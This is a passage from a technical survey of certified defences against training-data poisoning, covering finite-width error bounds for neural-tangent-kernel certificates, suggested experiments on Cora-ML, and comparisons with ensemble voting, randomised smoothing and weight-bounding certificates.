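If no gradient is longer than $G$, the weights have moved at most $CmG$. The network's score then differs from that of an SVM with the network's own starting kernel by at most

$$\tfrac32\,h\,(CmG)^2 .$$

One third of this comes from the curvature of the output at the test point. The rest comes from changes in the gradients at the training points, which alter the direction the weights move. As C decreases, the bound shrinks in proportion to C², while the margin shrinks only in proportion to C. The error in the starting kernel contributes an amount proportional to C, so decreasing C does not reduce it relative to the margin.

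For larger values of C, some training points reach the margin and their weights stop growing. The worst-case margin then no longer rises in proportion to C, but the bound on the gap still does.

### One network, many poisoned datasets

A theorem about one training set is not enough for a certificate, because the attacker can choose among many. The gap has to be small for all of them with the same starting weights. The simplest way to ensure this is the union bound, which adds up the probabilities of failure. If the bound fails with probability at most $e^{-cw}$ for each of $N$ possible training sets, it fails for at least one of them with probability at most

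$$N e^{-cw}=e^{\ln N-cw}.$$

The width $w$ therefore has to exceed $(\ln N)/c$ by some margin. For a failure probability of 0.1%, $cw$ has to exceed $\ln N$ by 6.9.

| Attack | $\ln N$ |
|---|---|
| Up to one flip among 20 labels | 3.0 |
| Up to six flips among 20 labels | 11 |
| Up to 1,000 flips among 50,000 labels, two classes | 4,900 |
| The same with ten classes, so nine new classes per flip | 7,100 |

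For the small graphs in LabelCert's experiments, the extra burden is minor. For CIFAR-10, the width would have to be at least about $7{,}100/c$, and $c$ could be far below 1.

The failure probability of $e^{-\Omega(w)}$ is too optimistic for a gap of order $\ln w/\sqrt w$. The error in the starting kernel behaves like the error in an average of $w$ random terms, so $\ln w/\sqrt w$ is at most a few times $\ln w$ standard deviations. The chance of exceeding it is roughly $e^{-c(\ln w)^2}$, and at a width of 10,000, $(\ln w)^2$ is only 85, far smaller than $w$. Liu and colleagues claim only "high probability" for their theorems on the Hessian.

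The exponent can be proportional to the width $w$ if the certifier allows a gap ε that stays fixed as $w$ grows. The chance of a kernel error larger than ε is then about $e^{-c\varepsilon^2w}$, so the union bound requires a width of about $(\ln N)/(c\varepsilon^2)$. Making ε ten times smaller requires a network 100 times as wide.

For label flips, however, the proof does not need to count labellings. The starting kernel does not depend on the labels, and the Hessian bound holds for all weights within the fixed distance, whichever labels led to them. If every kernel entry is accurate and every Hessian is small, the gap is small for all labellings at once. With 20 labels and one test point, there are 230 distinct kernel entries, leaving out the test point's entry with itself, and they add $\ln 230 \approx 5.4$ to the exponent. With a small C, the vote uses only the entries between the test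 point and the training points. For CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 entries, which add 10.8 to the exponent instead of 7,100.

Altered inputs are harder because they form a continuous set, and a union bound can only add up finitely many cases. One solution is to place a grid over the allowed inputs, apply the bound at every grid point, and bound how much the scores can change between grid points. Each Cora-ML node has 384 features, and the attacker may change each by up to δ. Ten grid values per feature bring every altered input to within δ/10 of the grid in each feature, but they make $10^{384}$ grid points for one node, a number whose natural logarithm is about 884. If the attacker can alter all 20 labelled nodes of the two-class version, the logarithm for all combinations is about 17,700. Working with kernel entries avoids counting combinations of all 20 nodes, but each entry must still be accurate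 over the whole range of its inputs. The certifier also needs a proof that neither the kernel nor the trained network changes much between neighbouring grid points.

### Depth, dataset size and missing constants

The constants in these bounds depend on the architecture and the data. Chen and colleagues give the most detailed version. For a test point, $n$ training points and a network that stays within a distance $R$ of its starting weights, they bound the gap by

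$$O\Big(\frac{e^{\beta\lVert Q_t\rVert}\,R^{3L+1}\,\rho\,n\,\ln w}{\lambda\sqrt w}\Big).$$

Here $Q_t$ is the list of starting kernel values between the test point and the training points, ρ limits the slope of the loss, and β limits how quickly that slope changes. (Appendix E of Sabanayagam and colleagues has the same ρ but describes it as a limit on the slope of the activation.)

The factor $R^{3L+1}$ makes the bound grow exponentially with depth when $R$ is above 1. For $R=2$, it is 16 with one hidden layer, 128 with two and 8,192 with four. The Hessian bound of Liu and colleagues grows similarly with depth unless no layer can magnify differences between its inputs. Large square Gaussian weight matrices, scaled in the usual way, can about double such a difference. With this doubling at each layer, the main factor in their bound rises from 7 with one hidden layer to more than 16,000 with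 four. Offsetting that increase through width alone would take a network over five million times as wide. These are worst-case limits, and the real effect of depth may be much smaller.

The number of training points enters the bound through $n/\lambda$, which is $Cm$ in the notation of the certificates. ScaLabelCert's condition keeps this product small by requiring C to shrink as the dataset grows. With the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel, inputs of length 1 and C = 1/(2m), the product is 0.5 for any number of labels. In LabelCert's experiments, it is 0.02 for most one-hidden-layer graph models on the synthetic graphs, where C is 0.001, and 200 for the graph convolutional network on Polblogs, where C is 10. The kernels in these experiments have different scales, so the gaps need not differ by the same factor.

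The exponential factor in the bound can be enormous. When the loss is half the squared error, β is 1. If 50,000 training points are at right angles to the test point, each kernel value is 0.318 and the factor exceeds $10^{30}$. The bound probably overstates the error, because it allows small differences to compound during training, whereas a convex loss tends to dampen them.

A more basic problem for the SVM is that the theorem assumes the slope of the loss changes smoothly. The slope of the hinge loss jumps at the kink, so no finite β exists. The finite-width bound of Chen and colleagues therefore covers the logistic loss but not the hinge loss that LabelCert and QPCert use. A sufficiently small C avoids the problem, because training then never reaches the kink and the hinge loss is linear throughout.

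Sabanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute their bound without the constants in its derivation. They note that research on the neural tangent kernel has mostly proved convergence in O-notation without working out the constants, and they call finding them an open question. Without them, we cannot compare Δ with a margin or use the table of rates above to tell whether a width of 10,000 is enough.

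### A network with computable constants

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for the tanh network at the start of this section. Training adjusts only the hidden weights, all inputs have length 1, and we centre the output by subtracting its starting value. The penalty is half the squared distance from the starting weights, and C = 1/m.

The gradient norm of this network never exceeds 1, and its Hessian norm never exceeds $0.77/\sqrt w$. The weights therefore move at most $Cm=1$, and no training point can cross the margin. At a width of 10,000, the bound $\frac32h(CmG)^2$ gives a gap of at most 0.012 between the network and an SVM that uses the network's kernel at initialization.

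The starting kernel needs a probabilistic bound. Each entry is an average of w = 10,000 independent terms that lie in an interval of length at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such averages, limits the chance of an error above η to $2e^{-2w\eta^2}$. For 20 training points and a total failure probability of 0.1%, this gives η = 0.023. The two parts add up to Δ ≈ 0.035.

Because C = 1/m, the SVM's score is the average of the signed kernel values. With probability at least 99.9%, no label-flipping attack within the budget can change the finite network's prediction if the SVM's worst-case margin at the test point is above 0.035. The guarantee holds for all labellings simultaneously and weakens only slightly with more data. With 50,000 training points, η rises to 0.030 and Δ to 0.042.

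Altered training inputs require a wider network. With 384 features and the grid described above, keeping η at 0.023 for 20 training points would take a width of about 840,000, plus an allowance for the distance between grid points.

These numbers apply to a very simple network trained to convergence with very small steps. If training also adjusts the output weights, and these are initialized from a Gaussian, the gradients and Hessians no longer have fixed upper bounds. Deeper networks add the factors described above. The kernel also differs from the published ones because it includes only the hidden weights' contribution.

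### What the papers can claim

Mohgaonkar and colleagues call their certificate "asymptotically exact", which is fair if the network's training meets the conditions for the kernel equivalence. At infinite width, the certificate gives the true limit of robustness. As the width grows, the probability that the certificate's result for a given test point holds for a finite network approaches 1, unless the worst-case margin is exactly zero. Predictions with smaller margins need wider networks for this probability to be high.

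The three certificate papers give no value of Δ for a particular trained network with, say, 1,000 hidden units. Without that value, a positive optimum is evidence that the network's prediction is robust, but does not prove it.

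## Testing whether finite networks behave as the limit predicts

The error bounds have unknown constants, so finding out whether a network with 1,000 hidden units follows its kernel limit requires training the network and comparing the two. Researchers have made such comparisons since 2019, mostly on clean data and mostly by comparing accuracy. But a certificate depends on whether individual predictions stay the same after training on the attacker's labels.

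### Early comparisons on clean data

In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (2019), Lee, Xiao and colleagues trained networks alongside their linearised versions. The two agreed closely at practical widths, across several architectures, optimisers and loss functions. The tangent kernel's change during training shrank almost in proportion to 1/width, faster than the 1/√width the theory guaranteed.

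In the same year, Arora and colleagues reported CIFAR-10 accuracies of 77.43% for the kernel and 82.92% for the matching finite network. These accuracies only loosely limit how often the two classifiers disagree on individual images. They must disagree on at least 5.5% of the test images, but could disagree on almost 40% if they make their mistakes on different images. For many images, a certificate for the kernel would then concern a class that the network doesn't predict.

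*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* extended the comparison in 2020 to many more training choices. Kernels were more accurate than finite fully connected networks but less accurate than finite convolutional ones. Finite networks behaved more like the limit when the researchers centred the networks' outputs and averaged over several networks, while weight decay and large learning rates broke the correspondence. The weight decay result fits the calculations above, in which ordinary weight decay changes or destroys the limiting kernel.

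### Random starting kernels and kernels that move

A finite network's kernel differs from the limiting one before training, because the starting weights are random, and it changes further during training. A very small model shows how differently these two errors depend on width. Take a network without a non-linearity whose only input is the number 1:

$$f=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_jw_j,\qquad K=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}(a_j^2+w_j^2).$$

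Here $K$ is its tangent kernel, and all weights start as standard Gaussian draws. Under gradient flow without a penalty, the output and the kernel follow

$$\frac{df}{d\tau}=-\ell' K,\qquad \frac{dK}{d\tau}=-\frac{4}{k}\,\ell' f .$$

Dividing one equation by the other removes both the loss and the training time, and integrating gives

$$K^2-K_0^2=\frac4k\,(f^2-f_0^2).$$

The starting kernel $K_0$ has mean 2 and standard deviation $2/\sqrt k$. If it equals 2 and the output rises from 0 to 1, the final kernel is $2\sqrt{1+1/k}$. The table gives both errors, the random spread at the start and the change during training, as a share of the limiting value. Its last column uses a different scaling, with a factor of $1/k$ in front of the sum.

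| Width $k$ | Random variation at the start | Growth in training, factor $1/\sqrt k$ | Growth in training, factor $1/k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 4.9% | 41% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 0.05% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.005% | 41% |

With the usual factor, the random start matters far more than the movement, and the movement shrinks as 1/width, as Lee, Xiao and colleagues observed in real networks. The random start can reduce accuracy on its own. The kernels that Arora and colleagues took from single untrained, random networks were less accurate than the exact kernel.

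The random error is also easier to remove. For a network with one hidden layer, the starting kernel is an average of independent terms that each have the limiting kernel as their mean, so it is correct on average at any width. A certifier can reduce the random error by averaging over many networks, or avoid it by using the network's own starting kernel in the certificate, but neither method reduces the error caused by the kernel changing during training.

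### Lazy training does not come from width alone

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2019), Chizat, Oyallon and Bach named lazy training and showed that it depends on the scale of a model's output. If the output is multiplied by a large constant $\alpha$, the weights need to move only slightly to fit the labels, so even a small model stays close to its linearisation. In the example above, the unscaled sum then has to rise only to $1/\alpha$, and the kernel grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+1/(\alpha^2k)}$. With one hidden unit and $\alpha=10$, the kernel grows by 0.5%, the same as with 100 units and $\alpha=1$.

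Such a lazy network may still not match the infinite-width kernel. With one hidden unit, the starting kernel varies by 100% of its mean from one random draw to the next, and because it hardly changes in training, it stays near that random value. A kernel certificate therefore requires both a lazy network and a starting kernel close to the infinite-width one.

The last column of the table shows that the reverse also happens. With the factor $1/k$, the weights have to move much further to produce the same output, and the kernel grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at every width. The gradients are also smaller, so the step size has to grow in proportion to $k$ for training to take the same time. Adding units to such a network brings it closer to an infinite-width limit, but in that limit the kernel keeps changing as the network learns. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and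 Hu, 2021) studies such limits for deep networks, and the field theory of kernel evolution mentioned earlier describes how the kernel changes in them.

In the one-input example the kernel only gets larger, which cannot change a predicted class. With several features, training can also change which features the kernel uses. A model that Woodworth and colleagues analysed in 2020 shows this without any reference to width:

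$$f(x)=\sum_i (u_i^2-v_i^2)\,x_i .$$

All the weights $u_i$ and $v_i$ start at the same value, so the output starts at zero. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8, 1), both with label +1, and the test input is (1, −1, 1). Gradient flow on the squared loss fits both labels exactly from any starting value, but the test score depends on that value.

| Starting value of the weights | Test score |
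|---|---|
| Very large | 0.175 |
| 1 | 0.166 |
| 0.41 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.66 |
| Close to zero | −1.25 |

If the starting value is large, the model is lazy and its kernel stays proportional to $x\cdot x'$. If it is small, the model learns to rely on the second feature, which the two training inputs share, and predicts a different class. A kernel certificate would be valid for the lazy model, but it would certify a class that the other model does not predict.

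Feature learning also undermines the assumption in LabelCert and ScaLabelCert that flipping a label leaves the kernel unchanged. If the attacker flips the second label in this example and the starting value is close to zero, the trained model uses the first and third features but not the second. The flip has therefore changed the similarities between inputs, and no certificate with a fixed kernel accounts for that change.

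Feature learning often makes networks better. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks classified images less accurately when trained in the lazy regime. A developer who adopts NTK scaling, small steps and a distance penalty to satisfy a certificate may therefore end up with a less accurate network.

### Attacks computed on infinitely wide networks

Poisoning attacks provide some evidence that the infinite-width limit is useful for predicting how poisoned finite networks behave. Training a network for every candidate attack takes a lot of computation, so attackers use a surrogate that takes less, and the limit is a convenient one. In *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2021), Yuan and Wu used the tangent kernel to predict which small changes to training images, with the labels left correct, would most reduce accuracy on clean test images. The altered datasets also reduced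 the accuracy of ordinary convolutional and residual networks, even though the attack had not used their architectures.

Sabanayagam and colleagues describe a 2024 label-flipping attack on graphs by Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski. The attack replaces a graph convolutional network with its NTK and a regression loss to solve the attacker's bilevel problem. Flipping one label reduced the accuracy of graph convolutional networks by more than 17% on a small version of Cora-ML. Because LabelCert uses a hinge loss instead of a regression loss, the result supports the kernel approach in general more than it supports LabelCert.

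If training a finite network on the altered data changes its prediction, the attack has transferred and that network is vulnerable, however the attacker found the alteration. A successful transfer also suggests that the kernel ranks training points by influence in roughly the right order.

The same success is much weaker evidence about robustness. An attacker needs only one labelling that works, and a surrogate with large errors can still find one. A certificate is correct only if every labelling within the budget fails, including those the surrogate predicts are harmless. In the six-point example used for ScaLabelCert, flipping the label at −30° or the one at 30° leaves exactly the same vote, 0.68, in the infinite-width limit. In a finite network, one of the two flips will usually do more damage. A solver returns only one of them, so a test of that one may miss the flip that works.

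Attacks that fail to transfer are also hard to interpret, because the network may be more robust than its limit or may have a different weak point.

### What the certificate papers tested

The certified accuracies that Sabanayagam and colleagues and Gosch and colleagues report are for infinitely wide networks, as are the ScaLabelCert paper's curves of accuracy against C. Mohgaonkar and colleagues trained finite models on CIFAR-10, but each was a single linear layer on top of the SimCLR features, trained for two epochs. They certified these models with a different method, which bounds every parameter update that poisoned data could cause. ScaLabelCert certified more predictions than that method, but the two certificates apply to different classifiers, so the comparison does not show whether a finite network keeps the predictions that ScaLabelCert certifies for its infinite-width limit. Mohgaonkar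 and colleagues describe ScaLabelCert as best suited to infinite-width networks and call for certificates that use the internals of finite ones.

The most direct experiment is to train finite networks on the worst-case labels and count how many certified predictions change. This takes little computation for small datasets, but neither label-flipping paper reports it.

### A test that a reader can run

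A good first test is the fully connected network on two-class Cora-ML, which has 20 labelled nodes and 1,225 others to test on. Sabanayagam and colleagues used C = 0.025 for this network. If a tester scales all inputs to length 1 and uses one hidden ReLU layer without biases, that value just meets ScaLabelCert's condition. All the dual variables are then equal, so the tester can find the worst labels by sorting a list instead of solving an integer program.

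1. Compute the kernel. For each of 50 test nodes, sort the contributions of the training labels and find the certified radius $r$. Save two sets of labels, one with the $r$ most damaging flips and one with the $r+1$ most damaging, and the worst-case margin for each.
2. Draw starting weights for networks with 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 hidden units, using 20 random seeds per width. Use NTK scaling, and subtract each network's starting output.
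3. Train every network on the clean labels and on both sets of altered labels for each node, from the same starting weights each time. The loss is C times the summed hinge loss, plus half the squared distance from the starting weights.
4. Record whether the network trained on clean labels agrees with the SVM. Then record whether each set of altered labels changes that network's prediction.
5. For each width, plot the share of seeds with a changed prediction against the worst-case margin.

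No training point crosses the margin in this setting, so in the linear approximation each step covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. With a step size of 0.05, less than 0.01% of the initial distance remains after 200 steps. Each set of altered labels requires 4,000 short training runs, one for each combination of 50 nodes, four widths and 20 seeds. At one second per run, they would take a little over an hour.

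An exact certificate can be tested on both sides of its radius $r$, since in the limit $r$ flips never change the prediction and $r+1$ flips always do (apart from ties). An incomplete certificate can be tested only at $r$ flips, because a prediction that survives an extra flip does not contradict it.

A control with no hidden layer is worth adding. A linear classifier $f(x)=w\cdot x$ has the kernel $x\cdot x'$ throughout training, so its SVM equivalent is exact. Sabanayagam and colleagues also certified this kernel. Any disagreement in the control comes from the code, the stopping time or the step size, and the tester should fix it before attributing disagreement in other networks to finite width.

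For larger values of C, a tester can take the labels from the solution to LabelCert's integer program, which contains the worst labelling even when the margin is positive. The worst case in QPCert's solution may not correspond to any real set of inputs, so a tester would have to use a separate attack, such as the gradient-based one that Gosch and colleagues ran against the SVM.

### Reading the plot

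If the random starting kernel is the main source of error, changed predictions should cluster at small margins, and the range of these margins should halve each time the network width quadruples. In the six-point example, the worst single flip should change the prediction in about 4% of networks at width 64 and 0.02% at width 256. Multiplying every margin by $\sqrt w$ should make the curves for different widths roughly coincide. A tester could then estimate how wide a network must be for a given margin, at least for this dataset and these settings.

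If changed predictions at large margins do not become rarer as the width grows, the networks are approaching some other limit. The penalty, scaling or step size may be wrong, or the network may be learning features. Refitting the SVM with the network's kernel at initialization helps to find the cause. If this SVM matches the network but the SVM with the formula's kernel does not, the random initialization is responsible. If neither matches, the kernel has moved during training or training has not converged. Kernel movement that shrinks with width is an ordinary finite-width error, while movement that stays the same size indicates feature learning.

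Averaging the scores of many networks trained from different seeds gives another check. When the dual variables are equal, the SVM's score is linear in the kernel, so the average should approach the infinite-width score even at width 64. Any difference that remains with enough seeds comes from training.

If a prediction survives $r+1$ flips, the network is robust to those particular flips, but another set of $r+1$ flips may still change the prediction. If the network and the SVM disagree equally often above and below the threshold, random error is the likely explanation. If predictions from networks of every width survive the extra flip at large negative margins, the SVM describes those networks poorly, even though the error favours the defender.

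Cases where a finite network and the infinite-width limit disagree when both are trained on the clean labels should be counted separately. A finite network that starts with the other class can keep that prediction under every altered labelling and still contradict the certificate. Counting only changed predictions would miss these cases.

The same experiment can check the earlier calculation that a penalty on the output weights, which LabelCert and QPCert assume, turns the NTK into the Gaussian process kernel. The earlier example with one training point and a test point 120° away distinguishes the two kernels, because the NTK gives a negative score and the Gaussian process kernel gives a positive one. If wide networks trained to convergence with that penalty give scores near the positive value, the published certificates use the wrong kernel for them.

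### Testing the plateau

A collective certificate takes fewer training runs to test, because one set of labels is the worst case for the whole group of test points. Testing four widths with 20 seeds each takes 80 runs per budget.

It would be useful to test whether finite networks share the unexplained plateau. On Polblogs, the certified ratio of an infinitely wide graph convolutional network stays at 42.0% from three label flips to six. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that adversarial attacks have not revealed such a plateau, citing the attack by Lingam and colleagues. That attack may not find the worst labels to flip, so its results do not show whether finite networks have a plateau too.

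Training finite networks on the collective worst-case labels would give an upper bound on their certified ratio, since other labels might do more damage. If fewer than 42% of predictions stayed unchanged, those networks would be less robust than the infinite-width limit. If the share stayed near 42% at every budget, the finite networks' behavior would at least be consistent with the plateau.

### Why agreement is not a proof

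If no certified prediction changes in any run with 20 seeds, a given set of labels could still change a given prediction in up to 14% of networks, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 seeds without a change. The runs also cover only one labelling per test point and budget, while an attacker who can flip up to six of 20 labels has 60,460 labellings to choose from.

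At small budgets, a tester can try every possible set of label flips. Each trained network classifies all 1,225 test nodes, so 21 runs, including one on the clean labels, cover every case for a budget of one flip and one set of starting weights. If the training code is deterministic, the result is exact for that network and does not rely on infinite width. The tester can then compare it with the SVM's certificate to count the certified predictions that are vulnerable in the trained network, which takes fewer runs than the test on 50 nodes. But the result holds only for those starting weights, and a budget of six flips would take about 17 hours per network at one second per run.

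## Comparing and combining with other poisoning certificates

Kernel certificates apply to infinitely wide networks and usually have no proven bound on their error for networks of realistic width. Other methods certify finite models directly, but they may require training hundreds of separate models, give loose bounds, or work only on very small problems.

### Voting among separately trained models

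Partition aggregation, which ST-GPA applies to graphs, takes a vote among N classifiers trained on separate groups of the data, so a label flip can change at most one vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues build on a version for label flips that Levine and Feizi published in 2021. This version sorts the training points without using their labels and divides them in that order, so an attacker cannot move a point to another group by flipping its label. The classifiers can also share features that another network learned from the whole dataset without labels.

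Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for class $c$, and let $c^*$ be the winning class. The method certifies

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_{c^*}-\max_{c\ne c^*}\big(n_c+\mathbf 1[c<c^*]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

label flips. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed order, and the indicator accounts for this rule. The division by 2 is there because a vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up closes the gap by two. If 60 of 100 members vote for the second class in the order and 25 for the first, the certified radius is (60 − 26)/2 = 17.

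The proof for partition aggregation works for any classifier at any width. It only requires that a member retrained on unchanged data gives the same vote, so the random seeds must be fixed. If each point's group depends only on the point itself, adding or removing a point also affects just one member. Partition aggregation can therefore cover insertions and deletions, which LabelCert, ScaLabelCert and QPCert do not.

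Its main weakness is that N members can certify at most N/2 flips. Certifying 500 flips therefore takes at least 1,000 members, and on CIFAR-10 each of them would train on only 50 labels.

### Replacing the worst-case assumption

The vote-gap formula assumes that one label flip can change any member's vote, but a member that trains on 5,000 labels may need dozens. EnsembleCert, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues introduced alongside ScaLabelCert, uses each member's own certificate instead. For every member $i$ and class $c$, it takes the smallest number of flips in that member's group that would make the member vote for $c$.

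The attacker then looks for the set of changed votes that makes a rival class win with the fewest flips. A member that voted for the winner can keep its vote, which requires no flips. It can also switch to the rival, which closes the gap by 2, or to whichever class requires the fewest flips, which closes the gap by 1 if that class is not the rival. A member that voted for a third class can switch to the rival, which closes the gap by 1.

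Choosing one option per member to reach a required total at the lowest cost is a multiple-choice knapsack problem. Such problems can be hard in general, but here no option closes the gap by more than 2, so dynamic programming solves the problem in a number of steps proportional to N² for each rival.

Suppose an ensemble has five members and three classes, and ties go to the class that comes first in the alphabet.

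| Member | Vote | Flips needed for a vote for B | Flips needed for a vote for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | A | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | A | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | B | – | 7 |
| 5 | C | 3 | – |

Class A wins with three votes against one each for B and C, so the vote-gap formula certifies (3 − 1)/2 = 1 flip. A wins ties, so the attacker must give B more votes than A. The attack with the fewest flips switches member 3 to B with four flips and member 5 to B with three. After these seven flips, B has three votes and A has two.

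Putting C ahead of A takes at least 9 flips, 5 to switch member 1 to C and 4 to switch member 3 to B. But this leaves B and C with two votes each, and B wins the tie. Making C win outright would take 12 flips. EnsembleCert uses the smaller number, 9, which is much easier to compute in large ensembles. As with ScaLabelCert, the minimum over all rivals is still correct. Here that minimum is 7, so the certified radius is 6 instead of 1.

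The smallest attack changes the vote of member 5, which did not vote for A. A certifier therefore needs the flip counts of all members, not only those that voted for the winner.

With two classes, the result is exact if the members' certificates are exact. With more classes, ScaLabelCert can only bound the number of flips that would make a member vote for a particular class. The lower bounds give a valid certificate, and the upper bounds limit how much larger the true radius could be. In the experiments, the two results were nearly the same.

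### How many partitions are best?

Mohgaonkar and colleagues measured how many flips each correctly classified test image was certified to withstand, and took the median. With strongly regularised kernel regression as the base model, a few large partitions gave a higher median than many small ones. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 100, the median was 219 flips with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST with λ = 0.1, it was 356 with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200.

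The vote-gap formula could certify at most 5 flips with 10 partitions and 6 with 12, so almost all of the guarantee in the small ensembles comes from the members' own certificates. As the number of partitions grows, each member trains on fewer labels, until a single flip is often enough to change its vote. EnsembleCert and the vote-gap formula then give the same result.

The median covers only images that the ensemble classifies correctly, so an inaccurate ensemble can have a high median. Certified accuracy avoids this problem.

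The advantage of small ensembles also depends on regularisation. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.01, the median rose almost in proportion to the number of partitions. The trend reversed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. With weak regularisation, each member is fragile, so the ensemble's robustness has to come from the number of votes.

With small-C SVMs as members, the median hardly depended on the number of partitions on CIFAR-10 and MNIST 1-vs-7 until the two certificates converged. On ten-class MNIST, it fell sharply at first and then levelled off. A rough calculation suggests why the number of partitions can matter so little. Suppose changing one SVM's prediction takes 1,000 flips when it trains on the whole dataset. If the data are split into N similar groups, changing one member's prediction takes about 1,000/N flips, and the attacker must change about half of the N votes. The total is about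 500 flips for any N, as long as each member still takes several flips to change.

By the same calculation, splitting the data at all would halve the radius. This agrees with their finding that a single model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. They found this with small-C SVMs, kernel regression on MNIST 1-vs-7, and a linear classifier that uses randomised smoothing.

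Larger ensembles also take longer to certify. On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert needed about 5 seconds per test image with 50 partitions and almost two minutes with 500. At those rates, certifying all 10,000 test images would take about 14 hours and almost two weeks, respectively.

### Is the comparison with Levine and Feizi fair?

On CIFAR-10, ScaLabelCert certified some predictions of a single model against up to 1,000 flips, whereas Levine and Feizi's evaluation certified none beyond 500. With 1,000 ensemble members, the vote-gap formula cannot certify more than 500 flips, however robust the members are.

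Both methods start from the same pretrained SimCLR features but certify different classifiers. ScaLabelCert's model in effect compares an input with the average features of each class, while Levine and Feizi's takes a vote among many separately trained classifiers. The ensemble might withstand more than 500 flips even if the formula cannot prove it. The result is therefore better evidence of what each method can prove than of which classifier is more robust.

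Two of the other comparisons are fairer. EnsembleCert and the vote-gap formula can certify the same ensemble, so any difference in their results comes from how tight the certificates are. The comparison between a single kernel model and an ensemble of such models keeps the features, kernel and type of certificate the same and changes only whether the data are split.

### Adding random noise to the labels

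Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier that averages over random changes to its training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) apply it to label flips by changing each training label to a random other class with probability $q$. The smoothed classifier predicts a class that is chosen under most of these random labellings.

Let $p$ be an upper bound, below one half, on the probability that a rival wins. Mohgaonkar and colleagues give the certified radius as the largest whole number $r$ that satisfies

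$$r\le\frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)} .$$

With $p=0.001$, the radius is 1 if $q=0.1$ and 34 if $q=0.4$. The radius grows because a few deliberate flips hardly alter the distribution of labellings when the noise already changes many labels. This comparison holds $p$ fixed, but more noise also raises $p$ by making a rival more likely to win, so the actual gain is smaller.

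The method is practical for linear classifiers fitted by least squares because their scores are linear in the labels, so a program can compute a bound on $p$ directly. The guarantee is therefore deterministic, even though the classifier is defined through random noise. Smoothing methods that estimate such probabilities from random samples give guarantees that hold only with a chosen level of confidence.

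For these linear classifiers, though, ScaLabelCert's sorting algorithm now gives an exact certificate for the original classifier without adding noise, whereas smoothing gives only a lower bound for a slightly different classifier.

### Bounding the weights during training

Another approach follows an ordinary finite network through training and bounds every set of weights that an attack could produce. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, keep an interval for each weight. The starting weights are fixed, so every interval begins as a single number. At each training step, the method does the following:

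1. For each training point in the batch, bound the gradient over all weights in the current intervals, once with the clean point and once with every allowed change to it.
2. For each weight, assume that the attacker alters the points with the worst effect on that weight, up to the budget.
3. Widen the weight's interval to include every update that could result.

After training, the method bounds the network's scores at a test point over all the weights in the final intervals. It certifies the prediction if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

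The method covers label flips, bounded changes to inputs and backdoors. It also covers attackers who replace whole training points, if training clips the gradients to limit the influence of any one point. The attack budget applies to each batch, so a budget of five flips allows the attacker to flip five labels in every batch. The guarantee is deterministic but holds only for one set of starting weights and one order of the data.

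The looseness comes mainly from step 2. Suppose flipping one label shifts only the first weight, and flipping another shifts only the second. An attacker who can flip only one label can shift either weight but not both. The intervals allow both shifts at once, and later steps build on this error. Useful results therefore tend to require large batches and few epochs, and the bounds are weaker with several classes than with two.

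The method nevertheless applies to larger networks than the other certificates for finite models. In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a convolutional network to tell normal from abnormal retinal scans. Each batch had 6,000 images, half from a rare disease class that the network had not seen. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch (20% of the rare-disease images) could be false.

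In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) compared their certificate with partition aggregation and randomised smoothing on MNIST, using a linear classifier trained on 32 features. Their certificate was stronger than smoothing when few labels could be flipped, but weaker than partition aggregation at every budget. Partition aggregation used 3,000 models and would take about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for their weight bounds. They copied the curves for the two rival methods from the original papers, which used different classifiers, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of the certificates.

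The CIFAR-10 comparison between ScaLabelCert and weight bounds has a similar problem. ScaLabelCert had higher certified accuracy at every level of gradient clipping that Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried. They acknowledge that "the models are not identical" but consider the comparison meaningful because neither model has a non-linearity. However, ScaLabelCert's model gives every training point equal weight, while the other is trained by gradient descent. Some of ScaLabelCert's advantage may therefore come from a more robust classifier and some from a tighter proof. Strong attacks on the gradient-trained model would help separate the two by showing how many of its uncertified predictions are actually vulnerable.

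### Tighter bounds, one step or many steps at a time

Interval arithmetic is fast but gives loose intervals. An optimisation solver can find tighter ones by using the fact that all the weights depend on the same altered data. Sosnin and colleagues tested this on 128 two-dimensional points, with a ten-weight classifier and an attacker who can flip one label. The table gives the total width of the final intervals.

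| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Linear relaxation of all 14 steps | 207.7 | 2.6 minutes |
| Mixed-integer program, one step at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Mixed-integer program, all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Solving one step at a time gives intervals 13 times as wide as solving all the steps together. After each step, the program keeps only the range of each weight and not which label the attacker flipped, so the attacker can in effect choose again at the next step.

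*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) also uses mixed-integer programs to bound the weights that poisoned data can produce. Its programs are bilinear, meaning that they contain products of two unknowns, and it bounds each training step with a relaxation to keep the problem tractable. The bounds are sound and deterministic, and the method applies to continuous and discrete data. The table gives some idea of how much looser stepwise bounding can make the bounds, but its numbers come from a different program.

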